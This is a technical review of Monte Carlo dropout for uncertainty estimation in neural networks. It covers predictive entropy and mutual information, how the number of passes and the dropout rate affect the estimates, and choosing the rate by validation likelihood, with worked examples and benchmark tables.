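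Uncertainty in classification is usually summarized with measures based on entropy, −Σ_c π_c log π_c for class probabilities π_c, which is zero when one class has probability 1 and largest when all classes are equally likely. The predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged probabilities. In the example, if there are two classes, the average is (0.6, 0.4) and its entropy is 0.67 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), near the two-class maximum of 0.69. The three passes have entropies of 0.33, 0.67 and 0.61, which average 0.54. The difference, 0.14, is the mutual information between the prediction and the mask, which measures how much knowing the mask would reduce uncertainty about the class on average.

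Mutual information is zero when all passes agree. If all three passes gave 0.6, the predictive entropy would still be 0.67. People therefore read mutual information as epistemic uncertainty and the average per-pass entropy as aleatoric uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call this split a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as either kind depending on the model class and the input features.

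In an early demonstration of what repeated passes add, Gal and Ghahramani trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits, with a dropout rate of 0.5 before the last layer only. They then gave it twelve images of a 1, each rotated further than the last. It labelled the first five as 1, the next two as 5 and the rest as 7. Over 100 passes on the images labelled 5, the ranges of logits for different classes overlapped, and the softmax output for a class could fall almost anywhere between 0 and 1. Gal and Ghahramani suggested that in such cases the system should ask a person for the label.

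Separating the two kinds of uncertainty does not necessarily help find mistakes. *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026) evaluated a network that predicts features of brain tumours from scans, using a test set of 236 patients. One measure was average precision, which is higher when a score ranks wrong predictions above right ones. A random ranking has an average precision roughly equal to the error rate.

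| Task | Error rate | Predictive entropy | Average per-pass entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDH gene mutation | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| 1p/19q co-deletion | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Tumour grade | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.45 |

Predictive entropy was best or nearly best on all three tasks, although the confidence intervals for the mutation task overlap because there were so few patients. This seems natural for catching errors, since either kind of uncertainty can make a prediction wrong. Mutual information is more relevant for deciding where new training data would help.

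### The number of passes

Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes for their regression plots and showed that 10 gave a reasonable estimate of the mean and uncertainty. Later work has mostly used numbers between these. The benchmark in *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty, uses 100. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) used 200 and found no significant difference with 50 or 500. In the glioma study, the average uncertainty levelled off at about 20 to 30 passes, so the rest of the analysis used 30.

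The number of passes needed, T, depends on what one wants to estimate. Pim and Pryer derive the sampling errors. The variance of the estimated mean is the variance across passes divided by T, so a handful of passes usually suffices for the mean. Estimating the variance across passes takes more. If the passes are roughly normally distributed, Pim and Pryer's formula gives a relative error of √(2/(T − 1)) in the estimated variance, which is 47% for 10 passes, 26% for 30, 14% for 100 and 4% for 1,000. The plateau in the glioma study is for averages over all test patients, where such errors largely cancel, but the estimate for one patient after 30 passes is still quite noisy.

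The NLL has a bias that a larger test set does not remove. The averaged probability is correct on average for any T, but the logarithm curves downward, so an estimate that comes out too low raises the NLL by more than an equally large overestimate reduces it. The estimated NLL is therefore too high on average. *Variational inference for Monte Carlo objectives* (2016) uses the same inequality for a different purpose, training models with hidden variables, and notes that adding samples always tightens the bound. Suppose masks give the correct class 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 equally often:

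| Passes | Average estimated NLL |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.607 |
| 2 | 0.557 |
| 10 | 0.519 |
| 100 | 0.512 |
| unlimited | 0.511 |

For moderate T the excess is roughly v / (2Tm²), where m and v are the mean and variance of the correct class's probability across masks. Ten passes are enough here, but not when the passes disagree strongly. If one mask in ten gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and the others give it 0.001, the true NLL is 2.40, but the 10-pass estimate averages 3.76, because about a third of the time none of the ten passes samples a mask that gives 0.9. A comparison with few passes is therefore biased against the model whose passes vary more, which matters when the models differ in dropout rate.

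The mutual information estimate is biased in the opposite direction. It is zero with one pass and too low by a fraction of about 1/T with T passes, or 10% for 10 passes and 3% for 30. This bias alone would make the average estimate of epistemic uncertainty rise with T, then flatten at about the point where it plateaued in the glioma study.

Each prediction takes T forward passes but no extra training. Gal and Ghahramani point out that the passes can run in parallel, so a prediction takes no longer than with standard dropout. This requires spare hardware capacity, and the total computation is still T times larger. For small networks the extra computation hardly matters. In *Uncertainty Tube Visualization of Particle Trajectories* (2025), 50 samples for each of 225 trajectories took less than 400 milliseconds. For a large network that must respond immediately, 50 passes may take too long. If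 only the last layer has dropout, the software can compute everything before it once and repeat only that layer. Gillis and Trappenberg cite evidence that this clearly improves on a single softmax output but recovers only part of the benefit of dropout throughout the network.

Pim and Pryer propose to save passes by reusing masks between estimates with few passes and estimates with many, and they report gains for the same compute. This seems unlikely to beat averaging all the passes, at least for estimating the mean. The passes are independent draws from the same distribution, so equal weights give the smallest variance of any unbiased weighting.

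### One pass or many

The passes can also be combined with a geometric mean, which multiplies the T probabilities of each class, takes the T-th root and rescales the results to sum to one. Averaging the logits and then applying the softmax gives exactly the same result. For the three passes above, the geometric mean gives the correct class a probability of 0.64, compared with 0.60 for the arithmetic mean, and lowers the NLL from 0.51 to 0.44. It does better here because averaging log-odds gives extreme probabilities more weight, and the most confident pass was right. If the other class had been correct, the NLL would have been 1.03 with the geometric mean and 0.92 with the arithmetic mean.

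The single pass of standard dropout equals or approximates the geometric mean over all masks, but it leaves out the spread of predictions across masks. Suppose the full network outputs 0.9 in the regression example, the same as the average of the four passes. For y = 1.0, its NLL is 0.25, better than the mixture's 0.47, because the observation is close to the mean, where the narrower distribution has higher density. For y = 2.5, the full network's NLL is 5.35 and the mixture's is 3.88. MC dropout does slightly worse when the prediction is close and better when it misses badly, so which method has the better average NLL depends on how frequent and how large the misses are.

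Melis and colleagues compared the three methods on networks whose weights they did not retrain. Since the dropout objective is a lower bound for all three, they argued, one can train once and choose the method on validation data. The average validation NLLs, per digit, character or word, were:

| Data | Single pass | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.070 | 0.088 | 0.100 |
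| Enwik8 (characters) | 0.886 | 0.881 | 0.875 |
| Penn Treebank (words) | 4.110 | 4.093 | 4.080 |
| Wikitext-2 (words) | 4.236 | 4.235 | 4.228 |

The single pass did clearly better on digits, and the arithmetic mean did slightly better on text. The difference was traced to rare words. On Penn Treebank, the arithmetic mean improved the NLL of words occurring fewer than 20 times from 9.20 to 8.97 but worsened that of the most frequent words from 1.58 to 1.68. Averaging flattens the predicted distribution, which helps when a model gives rare words far too little probability.

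If MC dropout only flattens the predictive distribution, a method that needs less computation should do as well. Experiments with recurrent language models in 2018 tested this by dividing the logits of the single pass by a constant, the softmax temperature, chosen on validation data. This cut the single pass's perplexity on the Penn Treebank test set from 58.6 to 56.0 (perplexity is the exponential of the average NLL per word, so lower is better). The arithmetic mean of the MC dropout predictions at the training dropout rate got 56.3 with its own best temperature. It did slightly better than the single pass, at 55.3, only when the dropout rate was also lowered at prediction time. Recurrent models have since gone out of use for this task, but the control is still sensible. An improvement in NLL from MC dropout is not evidence of useful epistemic uncertainty unless MC dropout has been compared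 with a single pass at a tuned temperature.

A newer comparison, *Conditional Uncertainty-Aware Political Deepfake Detection with Stochastic Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026), includes that control. It tested two image classifiers on 600 real and synthetic images. For both networks, the single pass had a slightly lower NLL than the average of 20 passes (0.075 against 0.082, and 0.181 against 0.185). On images from generators absent from the training data, the 20-pass average was better (0.195 against 0.245, and 0.265 against 0.320), but temperature scaling did about as well (0.190 and 0.260). On the ordinary test images, however, temperature scaling raised one network's NLL from 0.075 to 0.166, although it is meant to lower it. That suggests a fault in the fitting, so the study is weak evidence for either method.

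## What the dropout rate does to the uncertainty

The dropout rate affects the spread of the outputs from the T passes in two ways. During training it affects the weights the model learns, and at prediction time it sets how often the masks remove them. Both effects can be calculated exactly for a model with a single weight.

### A model with one weight

Suppose the data come from a straight line through the origin with noise of variance 1, and ordinary least squares estimates the slope as w. Now fit the same line with dropout on its only weight, M, and no weight decay. Each pass outputs Mx with probability 1 − p and 0 with probability p, so the squared loss on one example, averaged over masks, is

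(1 − p)(y − Mx)² + p y².

Only the first term contains M, and minimising it over all examples is ordinary least squares, so M = w. The average output is therefore (1 − p)wx. With w = 2 and p = 0.1, its slope is 1.8. Dividing the surviving outputs by 1 − p changes the stored weight but not these outputs.

This shrinkage is the regularising effect. For several inputs, *Dropout Regularization Versus ℓ2-Penalization in the Linear Model* gives the general form. The average weights θ_k = (1 − p)M_k minimise

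Σₙ (yₙ − Σ_k θ_k xₙₖ)² + (p / (1 − p)) Σ_k θ_k² Σₙ xₙₖ².

The factor p/(1 − p) is 0.11 at p = 0.1 and 1 at p = 0.5. The sum of squared inputs grows with the number of examples, as the squared error does, so adding data does not weaken the penalty relative to the error. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's doctoral thesis, adds that the penalty makes the fit less sensitive to inputs that nearly duplicate each other.

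The rate's second effect is on the spread. With a single weight, the variance formula for a one-layer linear model reduces to

p(1 − p) w² x².

At x = 1, with w = 2 and p = 0.1, the standard deviation is 2 × √0.09 = 0.6, however many points went into the fit. For the exact posterior, with a flat prior and N training inputs all equal to 1, it is 1/√N:

| Training points | Spread with p = 0.1 | Exact posterior spread | Rate that would match it |
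|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.026 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.0025 |
| 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.00025 |
| 10,000 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.000025 |

The dropout rate that gives the correct spread is roughly 1/(Nw²), so it must fall in inverse proportion to the amount of data, N. At such low rates dropout hardly regularises, so a user can't get both 10% shrinkage and the correct spread from a single rate.

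### What held-out likelihood does to the rate

The predictive distribution in this model is a mixture of two bell curves, one centred on wx with weight 1 − p and one centred on zero with weight p. Suppose there are so many training points that w equals the true slope of 2. The expected NLL on new data at x = 1 is then:

| Dropout rate | Expected held-out NLL |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.419 |
| 0.01 | 1.420 |
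| 0.1 | 1.451 |
| 0.2 | 1.505 |
| 0.5 | 1.756 |

The best rate is zero, as it must be for a strictly proper score, because without dropout the prediction is the true distribution.

With less data, the best dropout rate depends on whether the estimate of w is too high or too low. If it is too high, a small positive rate improves the score by putting a little probability near zero, which covers the observations that fall below the prediction. With ten points, an estimate one standard error too high is 2.32, and the best rate is about 0.04. With 10,000 points, such an estimate is 2.01, and the best rate is about 0.0005. If the estimate is too low, the best rate is exactly zero at any sample size.

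Choosing the rate by held-out likelihood moves it in the right direction as data grow, but does not recover the posterior spread. With ten points and an estimate that is slightly too low, it gives a spread of zero, while the exact value is 0.32. The masks wrongly place the second bell curve at zero, and choosing the rate can only change that curve's weight.

The limit also depends on the model assuming the right noise level. If the assumed noise is too low, the extra spread from the dropout masks can make up the difference, and the best rate stays above zero. *Deep Insights* describes a network with an assumed noise precision of 50 that could not cover the scatter of the data without dropout.

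### The objection that the spread does not shrink

Ian Osband raised this problem in a 2016 workshop paper. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) corrected an error in that paper's derivation and stated the objection for any network. If every training example is duplicated while the dropout rate and the regulariser stay fixed, the average loss for any setting of the weights doesn't change. The best weights and the distribution of predictions over masks therefore stay the same. An exact posterior would narrow, because the copies would count as new observations. In the one-weight model with ten points, its spread would drop from 0.32 to 0.22.

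Osband and colleagues call this lemma "somewhat contrived", since nobody learns anything from real duplicates. Its force lies in the general point that nothing in the procedure registers how much evidence there is. They make it more concrete with a linear network that estimates the mean of a random variable by adding up d units, each of which the masks drop with probability p. After training, the spread and the mean of the output have a fixed ratio:

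spread / mean = √(p / (d(1 − p))).

In the one-weight model, where d = 1 and p = 0.1, the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean is 0.6/1.8 = 1/3. With 100 units it is 1/30. The ratio doesn't depend on the size or variance of the data set, and two data sets with the same average produce the same "posterior".

A spread that never shrinks can lead a system that acts on it to keep making bad choices. Thompson sampling chooses between options with unknown payoffs by drawing one sample per turn from the current belief about each option and taking the option with the highest sample. With a sensible posterior, the samples for the worse option eventually stop winning, and the total loss grows only logarithmically with the number of turns. Osband and colleagues proved that with dropout at a fixed rate the loss grows linearly, because a mask always has some chance of removing every unit behind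 the better option.

Their bound is very loose, as they note. The chance that dropout removes all d units is p^d, which is negligible for a hundred units. Ordinary variation between masks causes far more wrong choices. Suppose two options pay off with probabilities 0.50 and 0.51, each estimated by 100 units with p = 0.1. Each estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.017 across masks, so the rule picks the worse option about a third of the time, however long it runs.

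They also trained a small ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units on increasing amounts of data, and the dropout distribution did not converge there either. In their exploration tasks, where an agent earns a reward only by choosing correctly at every step of a chain, dropout failed on the longer chains even after they tuned its rate. This result is weaker evidence about the rate, because the squared loss common in such agents separately stops uncertainty from passing from one step to the next.

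### The reply, and what it leaves open

Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) accept the premise in *Concrete Dropout*. They write that with p fixed, a network can reduce its epistemic uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, and it can't shrink them far without fitting the data badly. They argue that p is part of the approximate posterior and must fall to zero as the data grow, either through a new grid search on validation likelihood or by learning it during training. The weight decay in the variational derivation also falls as 1/N, so the lemma's fixed regulariser departs from the method too.

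Lowering the weight decay does not by itself reduce the spread, so all of the reduction has to come from p. In the one-weight model with l = 1 and noise precision 1, the derivation gives M = wN/(N + 1). As N goes from 10 to 10,000, M rises from 1.82 to 2.00, and the spread at p = 0.1 rises from 0.55 to 0.60.

*Deep Insights* proves that, for linear regression, optimising p makes the approximate posterior collapse to a point as the number of data points N goes to infinity, as it should. When p varies, the objective has to include the entropy of the dropout mask. That term pulls p towards 0.5, but its size does not depend on N. The increase in the loss from dropping useful weights grows in proportion to N, so the best dropout rate is zero in the limit.

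The proof doesn't show how fast the limit is reached, but this is easy to work out in the one-weight model. Dropping the weight on every pass lowers the log-likelihood by Nw²/2, which is 20 for ten points and w = 2. The rate that maximises the objective satisfies p/(1 − p) = e⁻²⁰, so the dropout rate is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ and the spread is 0.0001, against an exact value of 0.32. The approximation allows the weight only two values, 0 and 2. Ten observations are enough to rule out 0, but too few to determine the weight to four decimal places. A fixed rate leaves too much spread in this model, and the optimal rate removes nearly all of it.

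Wide networks seem to err in the other direction and overstate the uncertainty, presumably because other units compensate for a dropped one and the fit suffers little. In the thesis, Gal fitted networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 units to points from a straight line with unit noise, and learned the rates along with the weights. Between 10 and 10,000 training points, the epistemic standard deviation fell from roughly 1.1 to roughly 0.6. Exact inference for a straight line would reduce the typical value from about 0.45 to 0.014. The comparison is a little unfair because a flexible network has more to be uncertain about than a line does, but a thousandfold increase in data ought to cut the spread by more than half. Osband and colleagues make the same complaint in a footnote, that adapting the rate improves the approximation but doesn't guarantee how large its error is or how fast it converges.

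*Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) lists the need to tune the dropout rate p for each layer, data set and amount of data as a drawback. An agent that collects data as it goes would have to retrain from scratch for every grid search, so Gal and colleagues turned to learning the rate instead.

*Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that even a learned dropout rate is a single number describing the uncertainty of a whole layer, whereas a Gaussian approximation has a width for every weight. In the one-weight model, p(1 − p) multiplies the variance at every input by the same factor, so changing p widens or narrows the uncertainty band without changing where it is widest.

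It is less clear whether this carries over to real networks, but Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik found something close to it in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* (2025). They fitted noisy curves with a gap in the middle of the training inputs, using networks with two hidden layers of 32 units and a dropout rate of 0.15. A Gaussian process and a Bayesian network fitted by sampling both became less certain inside the gap and beyond the ends of the data. The MC dropout band had nearly the same width everywhere, whether they trained on 15, 50 or 150 points. They kept the rate fixed throughout, so tuning it might have corrected the band's overall width, but probably would not have made the band widen in the gap. The band widened there only when they pooled networks trained from different random starts, which disagreed most where there were no data.

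### Width, output size and activation

The rate does not act alone. Verdoja and Kyrki (2021), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, worked through the same linear sum of K units and then checked the result by training. For targets with average ȳ, the variance across passes should be

K p(1 − p) ȳ² / (K(1 − p) + p)².

For large K this is close to p ȳ² / (K(1 − p)), so doubling the number of units halves the variance at a given rate. They trained networks with 500 units on 3,200 targets averaging 10, with either low or high noise:

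| Dropout rate | Predicted variance | Measured, noise σ = 1 | Measured, noise σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.076 |
| 0.5 | 0.199 | 0.214 | 0.249 |

The dropout rate affects the spread far more than the noise does, as the formula implies. Verdoja and Kyrki attribute the remaining differences to sampling, but they used a million samples, so sampling error is tiny. More likely, the weights had not all settled on the same value, which the formula assumes they do, since unequal weights with the same average give a larger variance. Verdoja and Kyrki never varied the number of training points, so their claim that the spread does not depend on it rests only on the formula.

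Because of the factor ȳ², the spread grows with the size of the output. For this network at p = 0.2, the spread is 2.2% of the prediction. Temperatures near 20 °C would get a spread of about 0.45 degrees. The same temperatures in kelvin, near 293, would get 6.6, although only the zero point of the scale has changed.

Verdoja and Kyrki saw the same pattern in a deeper non-linear network with one input and one output, trained on 32,000 noise-free points. The band was wide where the function was large and narrow where it was close to zero. On a noisy constant function, when the last layer had a bias (a constant added to the output), all the weights became zero during training and the bias stored the constant, so the band vanished. Without a bias, the band was equally wide everywhere and grew with the dropout rate.

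They suggest keeping dropout in the inner layers when outputs vary widely, because the non-linear layers after the last dropout layer can weaken the link between uncertainty and output size. Gal notes on the page presenting his thesis, *Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2016), that when the only input is a single number, a first-layer dropout rate of 0.1 removes it in one pass out of ten, and the sampled function then does not depend on that input. His remedy is to set that layer's rate to zero.

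A formula without N or the noise level can produce absurd values even at the training points. *NOMU* (2021) reports an example in which the MC dropout spread at every training input was more than 100 times the standard deviation of the noise. A single observation determines the function's value at that point to within about the noise level, so no posterior with a reasonable prior could be that uncertain there.

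However, in *Uncertainty Quality*, another chapter of the thesis, Gal trained tanh networks on atmospheric CO₂ measurements at rates of 0.1 and 0.2. The lower rate gave a smaller spread early in training, but by the end the two spreads were almost indistinguishable, whereas the one-weight formula predicts a ratio of 1.33. Deeper networks can apparently adjust their weights to offset a change in p, at least over a small range and as far as the plots show. The activation made a more visible difference. Far from the data, the spread of ReLU networks kept growing, while that of tanh networks, whose activation levels off for large inputs, stayed bounded.

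If weights can compensate for the dropout rate, then the length of training also matters, though this may not be visible in the loss. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* trained MC dropout networks on a toy problem where the loss levelled off at around 500 epochs (passes through the training data) and showed no overfitting until 10,000. The maps of uncertainty over the input space still differed greatly across dropout rates, numbers of epochs and network sizes.

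## Choosing the rate by validation negative log-likelihood

The right dropout rate for a real network depends on the amount of data, the size of the network and how far the weights adjust to compensate for dropout. No formula gives it, so people usually try several rates and compare their validation NLL.

### The procedure

```
split the data into training, validation and test sets
for each dropout rate p in the grid:
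    for each weight decay λ in the grid:
        for each random seed 1 … S:
            train a network on the training set with p and λ
            run T passes on the validation inputs and store the outputs
        regression only: find the noise precision τ with the lowest
            validation NLL, averaged over the S seeds
        score(p, λ) = validation NLL, averaged over the S seeds
keep the p, λ (and τ) with the lowest score
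retrain on the training and validation sets together
compute the T-pass NLL on the test set, once
```

At low dropout rates p, the variance across masks is roughly proportional to p, so a grid whose rates grow by factors, such as 0, 0.005, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, covers a wider range of variances than one with equal steps. The grid should include zero to show whether dropout helps. If the best rate is the largest or smallest in the grid, the grid should be extended, because a better rate may lie outside it.

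Every dropout rate should get the same number of stochastic forward passes T, preferably 100 or more, because the upward bias of the NLL estimate at small T would penalise the higher rates.

Two networks trained at the same dropout rate from different random seeds get different scores. In *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles*, Osawa, Swaroop and colleagues (2019) trained a small image classifier with dropout three times, and its validation NLL averaged 0.99 with a standard deviation of 0.026. One run per rate therefore can't separate two rates whose scores differ by 0.02. Each network should be scored separately and the scores averaged over seeds, because averaging the predictions first would score a deep ensemble.

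Suppose eight settings are equally good and each validation score carries random noise with a standard deviation of 0.026. The best of the eight will look about 0.037 better than it is, on average, and a larger grid increases this bias. Scoring the chosen setting on the test set removes the bias, provided nobody changes the grid after seeing the result.

After choosing the dropout rate, the user can retrain on all the non-test data, including the validation examples. This leaves no held-out data for deciding when to stop training, so the number of epochs has to come from the search. It is also valid to skip retraining and test the networks already trained during the search.

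### Noise precision and weight decay

In regression the noise precision has to be part of the search, because a wrong value can decide which dropout rate wins. Suppose two rates give the same mean squared error on validation data, 4, but the variance across masks is 0.2 at the lower rate and 0.8 at the higher one. Treating each prediction as a single Gaussian gives these scores:

| Assumed noise variance | NLL at the lower rate | NLL at the higher rate |
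|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.126 | 2.113 |
| 4 | 2.113 | 2.120 |
| Tuned for each rate | 2.112 | 2.112 |

The higher dropout rate has the better validation likelihood when the assumed noise is too small, because its extra spread makes up for the missing noise, and the lower rate does better when the noise already accounts for the whole error. The two rates do equally well when each uses its own best noise level, 3.8 for the lower rate and 3.2 for the higher. A good starting point for the search over τ is a noise variance 1/τ roughly equal to the mean squared error minus the average variance across masks.

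Because of the identity τ = (1 − p) l² / (2Nλ), the user needs to choose only two of τ, λ and the length-scale l. One option is to fix l, search over τ and calculate λ, but this requires a new training run for each value of τ. To save computation, the pseudocode searches over λ and then finds τ from the stored outputs, which takes seconds. The identity then gives l, so this method is consistent with the variational derivation.

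### The cost of the search

A grid of five dropout rates and three weight decays, with three seeds for each combination, takes 45 training runs. This is easy for a small network. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs, Osawa and colleagues trained an 18-layer network with dropout for 90 epochs, at about 46 seconds per epoch on 128 graphics processors. That is about 147 processor-hours per run, or 6,600 for the whole grid. Their processors date from 2016 and current ones are much faster, but the grid still takes 45 times as much computation as a single run.

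If each layer has its own rate, the number of training runs in a grid search grows exponentially with the number of layers. Four candidate rates take 4 runs for one shared rate, 16 for two layers, 64 for three and over a million for ten, and trying several seeds or weight decays multiplies these numbers further. Mosser and Zabihi Naeini (2021), in *Calibration and Uncertainty Quantification of Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks for Geophysical Applications*, point out that every setting needs a complete training run, which can take days or weeks for a deep network.

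Most people therefore use one rate for the whole network, although the best rate can differ between layers. When Gal and colleagues learned a separate rate for each layer on small regression problems, the rate on the inputs always fell to essentially zero. A shared rate has to compromise between inputs that should never be dropped and hidden units that sometimes should. With four candidate values, searching over two rates, one for the inputs and one for everything else, takes 16 runs instead of 4 and avoids this problem. Tuning one layer at a time takes 40 runs per sweep for ten layers, but it can miss combinations of rates that work only together.

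### The original regression experiment

The best-known use of validation likelihood with MC dropout is the regression experiment in Gal and Ghahramani's 2016 paper. It uses the set-up from Hernández-Lobato and Adams's 2015 paper introducing probabilistic backpropagation, a method that keeps a Gaussian distribution for every weight. The set-up has ten regression data sets, most of them from the University of California, Irvine (UCI) machine learning repository, and a network with one hidden layer of 50 units. Gal and Ghahramani averaged the results over 20 random splits into training and test data, except for the two largest data sets, where they used five splits for one and a single split for the other.

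Gal and Ghahramani chose the noise precision τ by validation log-likelihood. They searched with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to pick the next value to try. They set the length-scale l to 0.01 for most data sets and calculated the weight decay from the identity. This length-scale gives every weight a prior standard deviation of 100, so the prior barely restricts the weights. With 450 training points, p = 0.05 and a noise variance of 10, the weight decay is about 10⁻⁶, so the search over τ mostly tuned the noise level.

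Gal and Ghahramani used dropout rates of 0.05 and 0.005, which they justified by the small size of the network and the data sets. The paper does not explain how they chose between the two. At 0.005, dropout keeps all 50 hidden units in 78% of passes, so most passes use the same hidden layer. At 0.05, it keeps all 50 in only 8% of passes.

Later papers describe the experiment differently. Mosser and Zabihi Naeini cite it for a grid search over dropout rates on validation data. *Single Shot MC Dropout Approximation* (2020), which repeated the benchmark with 10,000 passes per prediction, describes the original search as a grid over four rates (0.005, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1) and several values of τ. The 2016 text contains no such grid. The 2020 paper followed the protocol in Gal's released code, so the grid probably comes from that code. The published scores come from the procedure in the 2016 text,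 so people who cite them as the result of a four-rate grid are probably mixing two versions of the experiment.

The table gives the average test NLL, which is the published log-likelihood with its sign reversed, so lower is better. The last two columns come from an update that Gal and Ghahramani added in October 2016.

| Data set | Examples | Probabilistic backpropagation | MC dropout | MC dropout, 10 times the epochs | MC dropout, two hidden layers |
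|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Housing | 506 | 2.57 | 2.46 | 2.39 | 2.34 |
| Concrete Strength | 1,030 | 3.16 | 3.04 | 2.94 | 2.82 |
| Energy Efficiency | 768 | 2.04 | 1.99 | 1.72 | 1.48 |
| Kin8nm | 8,192 | −0.90 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −1.10 |
| Naval Propulsion | 11,934 | −3.73 | −3.80 | −3.92 | −4.32 |
| Power Plant | 9,568 | 2.84 | 2.80 | 2.79 | 2.67 |
| Protein Structure | 45,730 | 2.97 | 2.89 | 2.87 | 2.70 |
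| Wine Quality Red | 1,599 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Yacht Hydrodynamics | 308 | 1.63 | 1.55 | 1.38 | 1.37 |
| Year Prediction | 515,345 | 3.603 | 3.588 | – | – |

MC dropout had the lower NLL on all ten datasets. On Boston Housing, the same network with p = 0 scored 2.59, so even a dropout rate of a few percent improved the NLL by 0.13. This is the only numerical comparison with p = 0 in the paper.

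The gaps are small compared with the variation between splits. The standard error of the Boston score is 0.06, which over 20 splits implies a standard deviation of about 0.27, twice the gain from dropout. A single split could easily have reversed the order. The median over splits was 2.34, well below the mean of 2.46, so a few difficult splits raise the mean considerably. The error bars in early versions of the paper were 4.5 times too large. This factor is about the square root of 20, so those versions presumably reported the standard deviation as the standard error.

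The search took little time, partly because Gal and Ghahramani trained each candidate for only 40 epochs and then trained the final network for ten times as long. They acknowledged that the networks had not converged after 40 epochs but considered the scores good enough to rank the settings. On Naval Propulsion, each split took 276 seconds in total, including 95 seconds for the final training, compared with 220 seconds for probabilistic backpropagation.

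That shortcut can leave τ too low, because a network that trains longer makes smaller errors and needs a smaller noise variance. Gal and Ghahramani kept τ the same when they multiplied the epochs by ten again. The effect may be large on Energy Efficiency, where the root-mean-square error was 1.66 in the original run and 0.47 with two layers. A plain Gaussian prediction with its noise level retuned to an error of 0.47 would have an NLL of about 0.66. The reported value is 1.48, close to what an error of 0.47 gives if the noise standard deviation stays at 1.66. A wide spread across masks could have the same effect, but an outdated τ seems the more likely cause. If so, the right-hand columns understate how well the better-trained networks could do.

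### The rerun

Training length affected results throughout the literature built on this benchmark. On Energy Efficiency, Naval Propulsion and Yacht Hydrodynamics, training for ten times as many epochs improved MC dropout's results by more than its lead over probabilistic backpropagation. Mukhoti, Stenetorp and Gal (2018), in *On the Importance of Strong Baselines in Bayesian Deep Learning*, found that later papers had often trained their own models to convergence but compared them with baselines trained for a fixed number of iterations. When they evaluated MC dropout under the same conditions as the newer methods, its scores improved significantly, and it matched or beat methods that had been claimed to outperform it.

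Gal had an obvious interest in this result, but the 2016 update had already shown that longer training helped, and anyone can check the argument by rerunning the benchmark. A grid search over dropout rates can have the same flaw. Higher rates make training noisier and usually slower to converge, so a short, fixed schedule favours low rates. Training at each rate should continue until the validation score for that rate stops improving.

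The undertrained scores may also have damaged MC dropout's reputation. *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks* (2019) cites a ranking, compiled from several papers' UCI results, that put MC dropout second to last. On a much larger task, detecting eye disease in photographs of the retina, it found that MC dropout gave better uncertainty estimates than variational inference with an independent Gaussian for each weight. It argues that the UCI benchmark has drawn too much attention to methods that do well with few inputs and 50 hidden units. Nine of the ten data sets have between 4 and 16 input variables, so a dropout rate tuned on them is a poor guide to the rate for an image network.

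### How much the rate matters

Osawa and colleagues measured the sensitivity on larger networks. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they found that p = 0.1 worked best for all three of the architectures they tried. On ImageNet even 0.1 performed badly, so they used 0.05. They called this high sensitivity a problem with the method. For LeNet-5, the smallest network, they reported the gap between training and validation scores on CIFAR-10:

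| Dropout rate | Accuracy gap (percentage points) | Log-likelihood gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10.3 | 0.34 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | −7.7 | −0.02 |

A large gap between training and validation accuracy means overfitting, and dropout at 0.01 did little to prevent it. At 0.2 the network did better on the validation images than on the training images, probably because training accuracy was computed with units missing and validation accuracy from an average of ten passes. They chose 0.1 because it combined a small gap with high accuracy and log-likelihood. The gap alone would be a bad criterion, since a network that fits both sets equally badly has no gap.

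Osawa and colleagues used an 18-layer residual network on both data sets and settled on a dropout rate of 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.05 for ImageNet, which has 26 times as many training images. If the best rate fell in inverse proportion to the data, as matching the posterior spread in the one-weight model requires, the ImageNet rate would be about 0.004. The tasks differ in other ways, but the tuning looks more like a search for the right amount of regularisation than for the right posterior width.

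Osawa and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 also show that the choice of criterion can determine whether to use dropout at all. Their 18-layer network had higher validation accuracy without dropout (86.0%) than with MC dropout at 0.1 (82.9%), but its NLL was lower with dropout (0.51 against 0.55). The two versions also used different training algorithms, so dropout may not explain all of the difference. The researchers tuned for accuracy and then reported NLL on the same validation images, so all of their scores are probably slightly optimistic.

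Zhang, Dalca and Sabuncu (2019), in *Confidence Calibration for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Structured Dropout*, used NLL itself as the criterion, on a grid with steps of 0.05. They compared ordinary dropout with structured versions that remove small patches of a layer's output, whole channels (the output of one filter) or whole blocks of layers. They used residual networks with 18, 50 and 152 layers on three image data sets: SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Each cell gives the chosen rate and the test NLL from 30 passes:

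| What dropout removes | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (single pass) | 0.289 | 0.333 | 1.42 |
| Single units | 0.35: 0.131 | 0.20: 0.212 | 0.20: 1.15 |
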